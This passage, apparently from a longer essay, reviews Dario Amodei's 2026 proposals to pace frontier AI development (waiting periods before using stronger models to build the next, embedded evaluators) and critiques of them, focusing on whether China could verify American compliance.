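Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the July statement and argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He proposed using embedded evaluators, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. China may see a contradiction in the last proposal, because the United States would be asking for restraint while trying to stay ahead.

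On 30 November he outlined an American law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic promised to begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

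Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerously powerful AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add at most 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is more useful but still a short time to negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify compliance.

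Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and criticises Amodei for giving it so little attention. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Their disagreement depends largely on whether China would agree to slow down, and whether the United States could tell if it had.

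Others distrust Amodei himself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed in September that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly under the guidance of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to have someone independent write and check the rules, but it does not make evaluators or waiting periods a bad idea.

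The proposals have a large gap as a way to reassure China, because nobody outside a company can see whether it is using a new model for research during a waiting period. Embedded evaluators could see this, but the Chinese government would have to take the word of people working inside American firms. If it sent its own evaluators, they would have access to the industry's most valuable secrets, and the United States would face the choice that Britain faced over its empty cupboard.

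A neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether each side was keeping its promise. Rendall and colleagues also mention the hope that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. An AI inspector might examine secret files, report a yes or no, and then delete what it had seen. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with it. Human inspectors raise the same worry, as Saddam's experience with the CIA showed.
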